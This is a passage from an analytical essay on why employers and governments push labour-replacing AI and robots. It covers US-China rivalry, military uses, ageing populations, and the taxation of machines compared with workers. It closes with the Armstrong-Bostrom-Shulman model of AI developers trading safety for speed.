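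Regulators can delay even a vehicle that works. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and the national road safety agency has sent Tesla 21 requests about how it certified the Cybercab. Tesla asked for more time and got 30 days, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*. Humanoid makers will probably face similar questions once their robots work beside people in large numbers.

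### Weaker now, but mostly delayed

Employers have much less reason today to replace manual workers than to replace some office workers. Payroll figures already show a gap in young people's office jobs, while most humanoid robots in factories are still being tested. This doesn't hold back the robot makers, which have raised money and built production lines on the assumption that the robots will soon work.

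If they are right, low wages will no longer do much to protect workers from replacement. Suppose the robot worked at a person's speed, cost $25,000, needed $6,000 of upkeep a year and shared a supervisor with nineteen others. It would pay for itself in about ten weeks where labour costs $30 an hour, and in 14 months where it costs $6. Chinese employers, who would lose money on today's robot, would have a strong reason to buy that one, and ageing populations and state support could make this happen sooner.

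An AI lab can offer a new model for office work to all its customers on the day it is ready, but manufacturers would still have to build every robot. IDC forecasts that more than 510,000 humanoids will ship in 2030, half of what Tesla's Fremont line alone is meant to make in a year. If all 510,000 worked two shifts at a person's speed, they would do the work of about 1.2 million full-time people, in a world with more than three billion workers. Manual workers would therefore probably have years of warning between the first robot that clearly pays for itself and the loss of most jobs like theirs.

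## Why rival governments promote automation

Public money could help robots pay for themselves sooner, and governments have their own reasons to provide it. Employers replace workers to save on wages, but a government may promote automation because its population is ageing, its army needs to do more with fewer people, its factories depend on machines from a country it distrusts, or a rival's economy is growing faster. Some of these motives favour replacing people, but AI that assists people would satisfy the others just as well.

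### Growth compared with a rival's

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size, and one grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 2%. After twenty years the slower country's economy has grown by almost half, but it is 18% smaller than its rival's. If both spend the same share of output on defence, the rival can spend 22% more. A government that cared only about its own citizens' living standards could accept slower growth in exchange for fewer layoffs, but one that fears the other country will find that harder.

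*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) traces this fear to the lack of any authority above states. Each state has to look after its own security, so it tries to preserve its power relative to others even if it has no wish to dominate them. The Trump administration has stated a larger ambition. Its summary page for *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and promises that victory will bring prosperity and national security.

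Governments also want growth for domestic reasons. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that rich countries can no longer afford the pensions, health care and other benefits they have promised, and that this makes their leaders desperate for a new round of technological progress. Whether growth from AI would pay for those promises depends on how governments tax it.

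A government that wants growth has a reason, which their former employer lacks, to care whether displaced workers find new jobs. In the earlier invoice example, the firm gained $250,000 a year by cutting eight clerks. If the eight find equally productive work elsewhere, the country gains the same amount. If they stay unemployed, the country processes the same invoices but uses an extra $230,000 of resources on AI, mistakes and reorganising.

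### Chips in place of population

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that wealth and population used to determine a state's influence, but that a large collection of capable AI agents rivals a skilled workforce, "effectively turning capital into labor". A country could then add workers by buying AI chips, the processors that run these agents, instead of waiting for children to grow up. Its power would depend on how good its AI is and how many chips it has. Carvalho similarly concludes that AI and humanoid robots could detach production and military power from population.

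An invented example shows how much the claim depends on the quality of the AI. Country A has 700 million workers and 5 million chips, while country B has 170 million workers and 40 million chips. The table shows the total work done by people and chips.

| Each chip does the work of | Country A's total | Country B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 person | 705 million | 210 million |
| 10 people | 750 million | 570 million |
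| 20 people | 800 million | 970 million |

Population decides the ranking until each chip does the work of about fifteen people. After that, chips do.

The addition assumes that a chip can do any job a person can. Suppose instead that both economies need four hours of office work for every six hours of physical work, and that AI can do only the office work. Once AI does all the office work and the former office staff have moved to physical jobs, the share of workers doing physical work has risen from 60% to 100%. Output can therefore rise by at most two thirds, and further chips add nothing. If both countries have enough chips to reach this limit, country A still produces about four times as much as country B. Real economies are less rigid, but the example helps to explain why governments that already lead in AI models also want robots.

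Hendrycks and colleagues themselves identify other sources of power. Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany used them more systematically in the Second. Even if a superintelligent system designed a perfect missile defence, the country would depend on its existing factories to build it. A country also needs a secure supply of chips, and nearly all the most advanced ones come from Taiwan, which China might invade.

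Electricity is another limit. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in full by the policy archive AGORA, acknowledges that American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China's grid has grown rapidly. It also identifies slow adoption by large, established organisations, rather than a lack of good models, as the main bottleneck. A lead in AI may not last, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who expect espionage to erode any advantage, and others who point out that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement and production. Chips may become one of the main sources of national power, but the evidence so far does not show them displacing the others.

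### Armies and arms factories

Military planners have the clearest reason to replace people with machines, because they do not judge a machine mainly by the wages it saves. An army might pay far more for a robot that clears mines than it pays a soldier to do it. In October 2026 Donald Trump signed a proclamation on robot imports that describes military uses for robots, including reconnaissance and the rescue of wounded soldiers, according to The Hans India's *Trump orders talks on machinery imports*. Few soldiers would object to being replaced in such dangerous work.

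Robots also matter to arms production. The proclamation links them to building missiles, aircraft and ships, and to the ability to increase production quickly in a war, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump picks trade talks over tariffs on robotics imports* (2026). A war can take workers out of factories just when the army needs more weapons. A government may therefore want more automated factories than companies would build for peacetime customers, and may be willing to pay for the extra ones.

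Much military work is office work. The Action Plan instructs the Defense Department to list office and operational workflows for AI to take over, and to try to move each one permanently to AI as quickly as practicable once it has been successfully automated. The plan also has the department and the intelligence agencies regularly compare American use of AI with that of rival countries' security services. If China's army automates its logistics, that will now appear in an American assessment as a gap to close.

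Hendrycks and colleagues expect any state that wants to defend itself to mass-produce drones and robots. They also want AI built into military command, where it can sort information faster than officers can, but warn that soldiers approving its suggestions at that speed may end up clicking "accept" by reflex. They would keep explicit human approval for severe or escalatory attacks. The need for speed therefore pushes armies to replace human judgement as well as labour, and the people who remain may have little real control over the decisions they approve.

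### Machines from a country one distrusts

A state that automates with a rival's machines gives that rival a way to harm it. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that many countries depend on Chinese manufacturers for key drone and robot parts, which China could withhold during a conflict. American officials have found a similar weakness in factories. The United States imports most types of robots and industrial machinery and makes less of this equipment than it uses, and officials worry that foreign machines could leak sensitive data, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026).

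The American response has so far restricted the supply of robots. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which must authorise devices before anyone can sell them in the United States, stopped authorising new models of foreign-made mobile robots, including humanoids. Models it had already authorised can stay on sale, and makers can ask the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department) for an exemption. The department considers whether applicants will build factories in the United States, according to Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026). The October proclamation is broader but has changed nothing yet. It orders trade talks, with a progress report due by late April 2027, and keeps tariffs as an option.

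In the short run these measures protect some American workers from replacement, though that is not their purpose. The July rule keeps most future humanoids out of American workplaces, because most humanoids come from China. A tariff would have a weaker effect. If a 25% tariff raised the price of the $60,000 robot in the earlier example to $75,000, an American employer paying $30 an hour would recover the cost in 21 months instead of 17.

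In the long run, the United States aims to have more robots and to make them at home. The White House proclamation raises the possibility of a programme to encourage investment in American robot production, according to The Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026). China is likewise trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it spends as much on its domestic chip industry every year as the United States committed in the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip factories.

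### Fewer people of working age

Ageing drove automation long before language models existed. Acemoglu and Restrepo compared countries from the early 1990s to the mid-2010s and found that those whose populations aged faster adopted more industrial robots. They argue that ageing creates a shortage of middle-aged workers, who do much of the manual work in factories. Fast-ageing countries also developed more automation technology of their own.

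Their lead in making robots has lasted. American car and aircraft makers buy their large robot arms mainly from FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, ABB of Switzerland and KUKA of Germany, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robot industriali, Trump li dichiara minaccia alla sicurezza USA* (2026). No American company makes comparable heavy machines. Ageing does not fully explain robot use, since American factories installed nearly 38,500 robots in 2025, the second-highest number of any country, partly because American industry is so large.

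China is now ageing too. By 2050 it will probably have fewer than two working-age adults per retiree, compared with more than 2.5 in the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Laid off for a bot, China's workers face an AI jobs squeeze*. Xuenan Cao, who studies technology and society at San Francisco Bay University, told the newspaper that automation could partly offset the shrinking workforce.

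A country can offset the effect of ageing on output with modest productivity growth. If the number of working-age adults per retiree fell from four to two, workers would go from 80% of adults to 67%. To keep output per adult the same, each worker would have to produce 20% more, which is about 0.7% a year over 25 years. AI that assists workers could plausibly provide that. Shortages are harder to solve in particular jobs, such as caring for the old, where demand rises as the number of workers falls.

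A robot that fills a job nobody will take doesn't take a wage from anyone. But a labour shortage can also mean that the pay is too low, and an employer who can buy a robot has less reason to raise it. Employers can also use the same robot in towns where people do want the job. China has both labour shortages and people who can't find work. Its urban unemployment rate is about 5%, but the rate for people aged 16 to 24 who are not students is roughly three times as high.

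### What the official programmes ask for

China's State Council (2025) set out the programme usually called "AI Plus" in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. The council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It directs agents toward jobs with labour shortages or high risks, and tells officials to steer innovation toward fields that create many jobs. It also wants AI to strengthen existing jobs and calls for more training in AI skills. A related programme for factories will select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*.

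The American plan leaves the choice between replacement and assistance mostly to companies. The administration promises a "worker-first" agenda and wants to fund rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI, so it expects some replacement. Later orders have mostly dealt with other matters. A December 2025 order is meant to shield AI companies from differing state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A June 2026 order covers cyber defence and rules out compulsory licensing of AI models, according to RTTNews' *Trump Signs Order To Promote Advanced AI Innovation And Security* (2026).

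| Programme | Replacing people | Assisting people |
|---|---|---|
| US Action Plan, civilian economy | Left to companies | Training in AI skills |
| US Action Plan, government | Automated workflows in the Defense Department | Language models for federal staff |
| US robot proclamation | Implied, since robots automate the building of weapons | Not its subject |
| China's AI Plus | Agents where workers are scarce or in danger | AI to strengthen existing jobs |

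Neither government has announced replacement as a general goal. But China's numerical targets measure how widely people and firms use AI, not what happens to jobs, so officials can meet them with AI that replaces workers or AI that assists them. The share of Chinese industrial firms that told IDC they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks the Chinese government's enthusiasm may bring AI into more fields sooner than in other countries.

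Governments' goals can also conflict. Trump has promised to revive manufacturing jobs, and iTiger's *After AI Push, Trump Administration Is Now Looking to Robots* notes that promoting robots threatens that promise. A factory that moves back from China and relies on robots adds to American output and security but employs few of the people who hoped to work there.

### How much of the race is rhetoric

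Governments may also exaggerate the rivalry, and several writers on international politics object to the idea of an AI race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to cut corners, whether or not a race existed. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh has since argued that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one, because almost nobody outside the West promotes its stronger forms. He thinks the real race to build AI that matches people at most tasks is between companies based mainly in the United States.

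Some of the people who promote the story of an AI race profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology companies promoting it in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It names Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others and now leads AI at Meta. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies use national-security rhetoric against regulation. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz's argument that America will beat China by out-innovating it, without "European-style regulations".

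The label "national security" proves little about motives either, because the American law behind the robot proclamation requires the president to consider the link between the country's economic welfare and its security. The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Unmanned Aircraft Systems and Unmanned Aircraft Systems Components* uses the same wording. Presidents have also used this law to tax imported cars.

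These critics do not all provide independent evidence, because Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the 2018 paper, the research behind the *Transformer* article and the passage that Amadori and colleagues quote. The 2018 paper accepts that the rhetoric reflects real changes in strategy, including China's announcement that it wants to lead the world in AI. Amadori and colleagues also quote an account of private conversations in which President Biden's senior officials judged every move by whether it would keep China from winning. The officials would have had little reason to talk this way in private if the rhetoric were meant only to persuade the public.

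Governments can also start a race because they believe one is already under way. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they worry that American behaviour could provoke it to do so. AI capabilities are harder to measure than missile stockpiles, so each side can easily overestimate the other. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. If Chinese leaders respond with a similar programme, the United States will face the competition it feared.

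The race to use existing AI matters more for jobs than the race to superintelligence, and there is stronger evidence that it is happening. China's AI Plus targets are for adoption, which its government hopes will give it an edge over the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states deter one another from monopolising superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any attempt. But states are unlikely to attack data centres over routine work such as processing invoices, so this kind of deterrence would not prevent ordinary automation.

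Most of the motives for civilian automation would remain if Washington and Beijing reached an agreement to end their rivalry. China, for example, would still have an ageing population and slowing growth. But a government that automates for domestic reasons can set its own pace, because unemployed graduates are a bigger problem for it than a few months' delay. Military automation is harder to slow, because the harm from a delay depends on what the other side does.

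## What governments gain and lose in tax when machines replace workers

Governments that promote automation also depend on taxes, and they collect very different amounts from workers and machines. In the United States, an employer pays more tax to employ a person than to use a machine, which encourages replacement. But the federal government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, so it loses money if replaced workers stay out of work.

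### A worker and a machine at the same price

A firm that needs one job done for five years could employ a clerk at $60,000 a year or buy a machine that does the same work and then wears out. At 5% interest, five years of wages are worth about $260,000 today, so a machine at that price costs the same before tax.

The employer owes payroll tax of 7.65% on the clerk's wages and none on the machine. The employer can deduct both costs from its profits, which the federal government taxes at 21%, but a deduction is worth more the sooner the employer can claim it.

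| Cost over five years, in today's money | Clerk | Machine, deducted over five years | Machine, deducted at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $260,000 | $260,000 | $260,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | $19,900 | $0 | $0 |
| Saving on corporate tax | −$58,800 | −$47,300 | −$54,600 |
| Total | $221,100 | $212,700 | $205,400 |

The machine is $8,400 cheaper than the clerk if the firm must spread the deduction over five years, and $15,700 cheaper if it can deduct the whole price at once, as American law now allows. With the immediate deduction, the firm would choose the machine even if it cost up to 7.65% more than the clerk before tax.

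According to Freedom Bunker's *Robo-cession* (2026), the Tax Foundation, a think tank, replies that immediate deductions only give machines the same tax treatment as wages, which firms have always deducted in full. The table supports this. When the firm deducts the machine at once, corporate tax reduces both costs by the same 21%, and the remaining gap comes entirely from the payroll tax.

For most decisions, the 7.65% payroll tax is a small incentive to automate. In the earlier invoice example, it adds about $37,000 to the $250,000 that the firm saves by replacing eight clerks, so the firm would have cut their jobs anyway. But the tax raises the error rate at which replacement stops saving money from 3.5% of invoices to almost 3.9%. It therefore makes firms more likely to choose "so-so" automation, which displaces people without making the work much cheaper.

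### How tax rates on machines fell

Economists summarise rules like these as an effective tax rate. For an investment, it is the share of the return that taxes take over the investment's life. The formula in the Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) is

(ρ − s)/ρ,

where ρ is the return the investment must earn before tax and s is the return savers require after tax. If savers want 4% and a machine has to earn 5% to pay them that, the rate is 20%. For labour, the effective rate is the share of the employer's total cost that the worker does not receive as pay or as benefits the worker values. The labour rate applies to the whole cost of a worker, while the rate on a machine applies only to the return left after wear. A 10% rate therefore takes much less from money spent on a machine than from the same money spent on wages.

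In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that the US taxes labour at 25.5%, mostly through income tax and the payroll taxes that employers and workers share. The rate rises to 33.5% if it includes the welfare payments people lose when they take a job. The tax rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. Rules that let firms deduct this spending sooner explain about half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s.

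Acemoglu and his co-authors calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. In their model, switching to these rates from the 2010s system would raise employment by 4%. The result assumes that people wouldn't save and invest much less if the government taxed their returns more, but the 2010s system would still be biased against labour if they responded somewhat more strongly.

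Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence that tax breaks for machines do not always reduce employment. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato compared American counties whose industries benefited a lot from early deductions with counties whose industries benefited little. Employment rose 2% more where the benefit was large, and wages did not change. Some of those jobs may have moved from other counties.

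Congress had planned to phase out the immediate deduction. In 2025 a firm could deduct only 40% of the price of new equipment at once, and from 2027 it would have had to spread the whole deduction over several years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 restored the full immediate deduction permanently. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that this cut the rate on companies' equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and the rate on ready-made software from 20.2% to 1.8%. These estimates use a different method from Acemoglu's, so they are not directly comparable with that series.

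Equipment that a company buys with borrowed money now has a negative tax rate of −21.2%, in effect a subsidy, because the company deducts the interest as well as the price. The rate for research is even lower, at −47.2%, which helps AI laboratories and other firms that do research. Yet the Congressional Research Service expects the new deductions to raise investment by only about 1.4%.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, call such deductions an unintended subsidy for displacing workers. That is only partly fair, because firms get the same deduction for AI that assists workers as for AI that replaces them, and they can also immediately deduct the cost of training staff. Firms that rent AI by the month could already deduct each payment when they made it, so the 2025 law matters more for robots and data centres than for office software.

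### What the government loses with a worker

The federal government collects about $15,200 a year in tax on the clerk's $60,000 salary, including $9,200 in payroll taxes and $6,000 in income tax at an average rate of 10%. The employer ignores this sum when deciding whether to replace the clerk, so the lost tax is an externality.

How much tax the government collects in place of the clerk's depends on who keeps the savings. Suppose AI could do the clerk's job for $10,000 of computing a year. The clerk costs the employer $64,600 with payroll tax, so replacement saves about $54,600. If the AI's supplier has no rivals, it can charge almost the full $64,600 and keep nearly all the savings as profit, on which it owes $11,500 in tax. The government gains that amount if the clerk finds an equally paid job, and loses $3,700 if the clerk never works again. If both suppliers and employers face competition,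 the savings go to customers as lower prices, leaving no extra profit to tax, and the government loses the whole $15,200 while the clerk is out of work.

RAND used the same two variables in a November 2026 brief on the whole American economy, modelling a shock that displaces 10% of employment. About two-thirds of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. The table shows how revenue changes, in percentage points of GDP.

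| Price of AI | Displaced workers | Labour taxes | Business taxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly price | Find new jobs | +0.2 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Monopoly price | Find no new jobs | −1.5 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Low price | Find new jobs | +1.6 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| Low price | Find no new jobs | +0.5 | −2.1 | −1.6 |

The labour figure of −1.5 comes from the brief, and the others are the total minus business taxes. Freedom Bunker reports the totals and the business figures for low-priced AI. RAND describes the four cases as extreme end points, not forecasts.

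Current law raises about 14.0% of GDP from labour and 2.8% from business, so the worst case cuts that revenue's share of GDP by nearly a tenth. Labour taxes rise as a share of GDP in that case even though people have lost their jobs, probably because falling prices shrink GDP in dollars, which makes every tax a larger share of it. If GDP fell by 10% in dollars, revenue would fall by almost 19%, but the government would owe just as much on its debt.

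The federal government also depends heavily on high earners. The top tenth pay 76% of federal individual income tax, about a third of all federal revenue. RAND expects AI to displace lawyers, analysts and software developers before lower-paid workers, and estimates that displacing even 10% of high earners would reduce revenue about as much as a recession. So far, the measurable employment gap is among people aged 22 to 25, who pay far less tax than senior staff.

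### Can profits make up the difference?

Price and Suresh (2026) find in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* that corporate tax rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour, even when a monopolist keeps most of what workers used to earn. This gap looks odd given the top federal rates, which are 37% on wages, 21% on company profits and 23.8% on long-term capital gains, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Profit that a company pays out to a rich investor is taxed at both of the last two rates, for a combined rate of about 40%, which is higher than the top rate on wages.

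Investors never pay tax on much corporate profit, though. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that American households and charities directly held only 37% of corporate shares in 2018. Most of the rest was in funds and accounts that owe no further tax. Also, if investors hold shares until they die, nobody pays tax on the gain.

Economic growth could still leave the government better off. John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Yale Budget Lab project that rapid AI growth would raise federal revenue by as much as $216 billion, or 3.3%, by 2030, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026). The gain would be about twice as large if workers kept their present share of national income. Greater inequality among workers would also raise revenue, because high earners pay higher rates.

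The technology think tank ITIF (2026) thinks automation is unlikely to cause a fall in tax revenue. It calculates that labour's share of national income would have to drop from 57% to about 52% in a single year for revenue to fall below the previous year's level. Over the last 73 years, the share has declined by an average of only 0.1 points a year. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse, but a slower decline would still be a problem because governments plan their spending on the growth they expect. On ITIF's figures, each one-point fall in labour's share costs the government about $40 billion a year. A five-point fall over ten years would therefore leave annual revenue about $200 billion lower than it would otherwise have been, when the government has more pensioners to support.

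Wage tax receipts have not fallen yet. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, individual income tax rose by 7.1% and payroll tax by 3.6%. Corporate income tax fell by 15.6%, or $71 billion, partly because of the 2025 deductions. AI is therefore reducing federal revenue for now through the tax relief on buying it, while the wages it might replace continue to grow.

Other countries depend less on taxing wages than the United States does. Income tax and national insurance contributions supplied 42% of British tax revenue in 2024/25, according to Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI*. Britain also taxes most consumption, while the American federal government barely taxes it. A consumption tax applies whether people or machines do the work, but it raises revenue only if customers have money to spend.

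### The intelligence curse

A government that depends on taxes from wages has a financial reason to keep people skilled, healthy and employed. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolt. If AI earned most of the income, the economic reason would disappear.

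Suppose, for example, that a year of school costs the state $12,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $60,000. If the state collects a quarter of those extra earnings in tax, it gets back $15,000, more than it spent. If AI halves the value of what the pupil learned, the state gets back only $7,500, less than it spent. Economists say that a ruler who takes a share of what people produce has an "encompassing interest" in their output. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this idea to a superintelligent AI. In the schooling example, the state's encompassing interest shrinks as people earn less.

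Drago and Laine's evidence comes from rentier states, which fund themselves with income from a resource such as oil rather than by taxing their citizens. Countries rich in resources tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has minerals worth over $24 trillion in the ground, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

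But the outcome varies widely between countries with similar incomes. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each was then ruled by one autocrat for decades. In Oman, Sultan Qaboos expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small circle kept the money, and infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

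Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers who face a credible threat provide welfare to win support and stay in power. Drago and Laine don't count this as a way out of the curse, because a ruler can return to repression once the threat passes. They also expect AI surveillance and cheap armed drones to make revolts much easier to suppress.

Drago and Laine accept that a state can avoid this problem in two ways. The first is good government, as in Norway, which put its oil income into a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials when it found oil. A study they cite, by Masi and Ricciuti, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries with fairly strong democracies did not. The second is an economy in which people still earn much of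 the income, so that the state continues to gain from their success. Saudi Arabia is trying to build one before demand for its oil declines, but a state living on AI would have less reason to, because AI does not run out.

### How far the comparison with oil holds

Oil gives a ruler money, but it does not make a schoolchild's future work less valuable. In an oil state, the school in the example would still return $15,000 for $12,000, so a ruler who only wanted money would build it. Rulers who neglect schools must have some other reason, and Eibl and Hertog mention that educated and prosperous citizens may demand political change. Labour-replacing AI would reduce the return on the school. In this respect the intelligence curse could be worse than the resource curse, and the record of oil states is weak evidence for or against it.

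People in a democracy can still vote after they lose their wages. Rich countries already spend heavily on pensioners, which shows that people can secure public money without working. But pensioners paid taxes for decades, and their working children have an interest in someone else supporting them. A large group of people who had never held a job would have weaker claims on other voters. Drago and Laine reply that a country that taxed AI to pay everyone an income could fall behind rival states that reinvested the money.

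RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports a similar difficulty from 26 crisis games played between April 2025 and May 2026. Players from government, business and civil society saw that adopting AI faster to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could mean losing ground abroad, and they found no easy answer. The games show what informed people worry about, but they cannot show what a government would do.

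Research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient warfare, which Drago and Laine cite, gives the argument some support. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could have bronze weapons, and power became more concentrated. When iron let rulers arm much of the population, economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine conclude that rulers share power and wealth more widely when they need many people, although they accept in The Intelligence Curse that an incentive does not determine what a society will do.

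Taxing AI is also harder than taxing an oil well. Price and Suresh recommend stopping companies from moving intellectual property to foreign subsidiaries to avoid tax. The research institute Brookings warns that firms run largely by AI could reinvest their surplus and show little taxable profit. A firm that earns $100 million and spends it all on chips has nothing left to tax when it can deduct the full amount immediately. Data centres, at least, stay in one place and can be taxed there. Loudoun County in Virginia lowered residents' taxes in 2025 partly because data centres paid so much property tax, according to Fortune (2026).

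If competition between AI labs keeps passing most of the gain to their customers, there may be little AI income for governments to capture. A government could not then fund itself from AI as Saudi Arabia does from oil, so the curse Drago and Laine describe would not arise. It would instead face RAND's worst case, in which it wants to support people who have lost their jobs but lacks the revenue.

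Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By this test, the United States is moving away from the curse they describe, since corporate income tax fell from about 9% of federal receipts to about 7% in the last fiscal year.

### Which pull is stronger now

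The tax advantage of machines currently has more influence than the fear of losing wage taxes. It applies to every machine an employer buys, and Congress has just made part of it permanent. The loss of wage taxes is mostly a forecast. RAND's cases assume that AI displaces 10% of employment, whereas the young workers' jobs missing from American payrolls are at most 1.2%. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told The Center Square in July 2026 that he had seen no sign of Congress grappling with AI's effect on taxes and spending.

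A fall in wage taxes as large as in a recession would probably change that, but Congress could also act sooner. RAND suggests replacing the employer's payroll tax with a tax on profits, which would end the penalty on hiring but require roughly doubling the effective tax rate on business income. It also suggests raising a company's tax rate as its profit per worker rises. In an example from RAND's *Preserving Jobs and Tax Revenue in the Age of AI* (2026), a company with $1 million in profit and 100 employees makes $10,000 per worker. If it replaces 90 of them and its profit stays the same, it makes $100,000 per worker and moves into a higher tax bracket. The company could avoid some of the increase by merging with a firm that employs many low-paid people.

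Other tax changes would replace lost wage taxes without affecting the choice between a worker and a machine. RAND estimates that taxing long-term capital gains like wages would raise at least $100 billion a year, and that a national consumption tax would raise $200 billion to $300 billion. Together they would cover more than half of the loss in RAND's worst case, which Freedom Bunker estimates at very roughly $500 billion a year. Some politicians and technology leaders would go further and tax robots or AI tokens, the units of text that models process.

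If Drago and Laine are right, these reforms have a drawback, because a government that depends less on wage taxes loses less when people stop earning wages. A tax on profit per worker avoids part of the problem by rewarding firms for keeping staff. But a government that had replaced wage taxes with taxes on AI companies would have a financial interest in those companies' growth.

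## How the actors push one another on, and whether that makes full automation inevitable

Employers, like governments, have interests tied to the growth of AI companies. Their subscriptions help pay for the computers that train a lab's next model, and a better model gives other employers a reason to subscribe, creating a feedback loop.

### Which links exist so far

The table splits the main loops into links. "Observed" means somebody has documented the link, "plausible" means there is evidence for part of it, and "conjectural" means it rests on reasoning alone.

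| Link | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' spending pays for computing | Observed | Laboratories' revenue and their computing contracts |
| More computing yields abler models | Observed | Laboratories train each generation of models with more of it |
| Abler models win more customers | Observed | OpenAI's sales surged after GPT-6 |
| More adoption means fewer jobs | Plausible | A gap in young Americans' employment, but none between Danish workplaces |
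| One state's programme spurs another's | Plausible | Both Washington and Beijing promote adoption, but each has domestic reasons too |
| AI companies' lobbying shapes policy | Plausible | Their campaign about a race with China |
| Employers that rely on AI lobby for it | Conjectural | Their interest in cheap, lightly regulated AI |
| Displaced workers lose the power to object | Conjectural | They can no longer strike |

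The first three links form a complete loop, but the loop would work equally well if every customer bought AI to assist its staff. It leads to job losses only through the fourth link, on which the American and Danish evidence conflicts.

Even a complete loop can fade out. If $100 million of extra spending on AI led, through better models, to another $60 million, and that to another $36 million, the total would level off at $250 million. If each $100 million led to $110 million instead, spending would grow until something else limited it, such as a shortage of electricity. OpenAI found with GPT-6.2 that a new model does not guarantee a bigger round of spending than the last.

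Feedback loops that run through politics are harder to trace. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" made up of AI companies' employees, service firms and infrastructure suppliers. They would defend AI's expansion because their livelihoods depend on it, as coal towns defend coal. Jedlička also expects people who lose their work or their independence to organise against this bloc.

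Displaced workers could no longer threaten to strike, but many would be skilled professionals, and Jedlička thinks they would be better placed to organise than the workers earlier machines replaced. Workers can bargain most effectively before the technology that would replace them works, but at that point many don't yet believe it will.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

Rivals can also push one another on directly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a ceiling μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

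A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not care which team succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All the teams are then in the same position, choose the same s and win one time in n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount d, its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than a rival's win, so it gains sed/μ. But in the cases where it would have won anyway, its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it d/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

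s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. More rivals and more enmity therefore both reduce safety. A high μ raises it, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by cutting corners.

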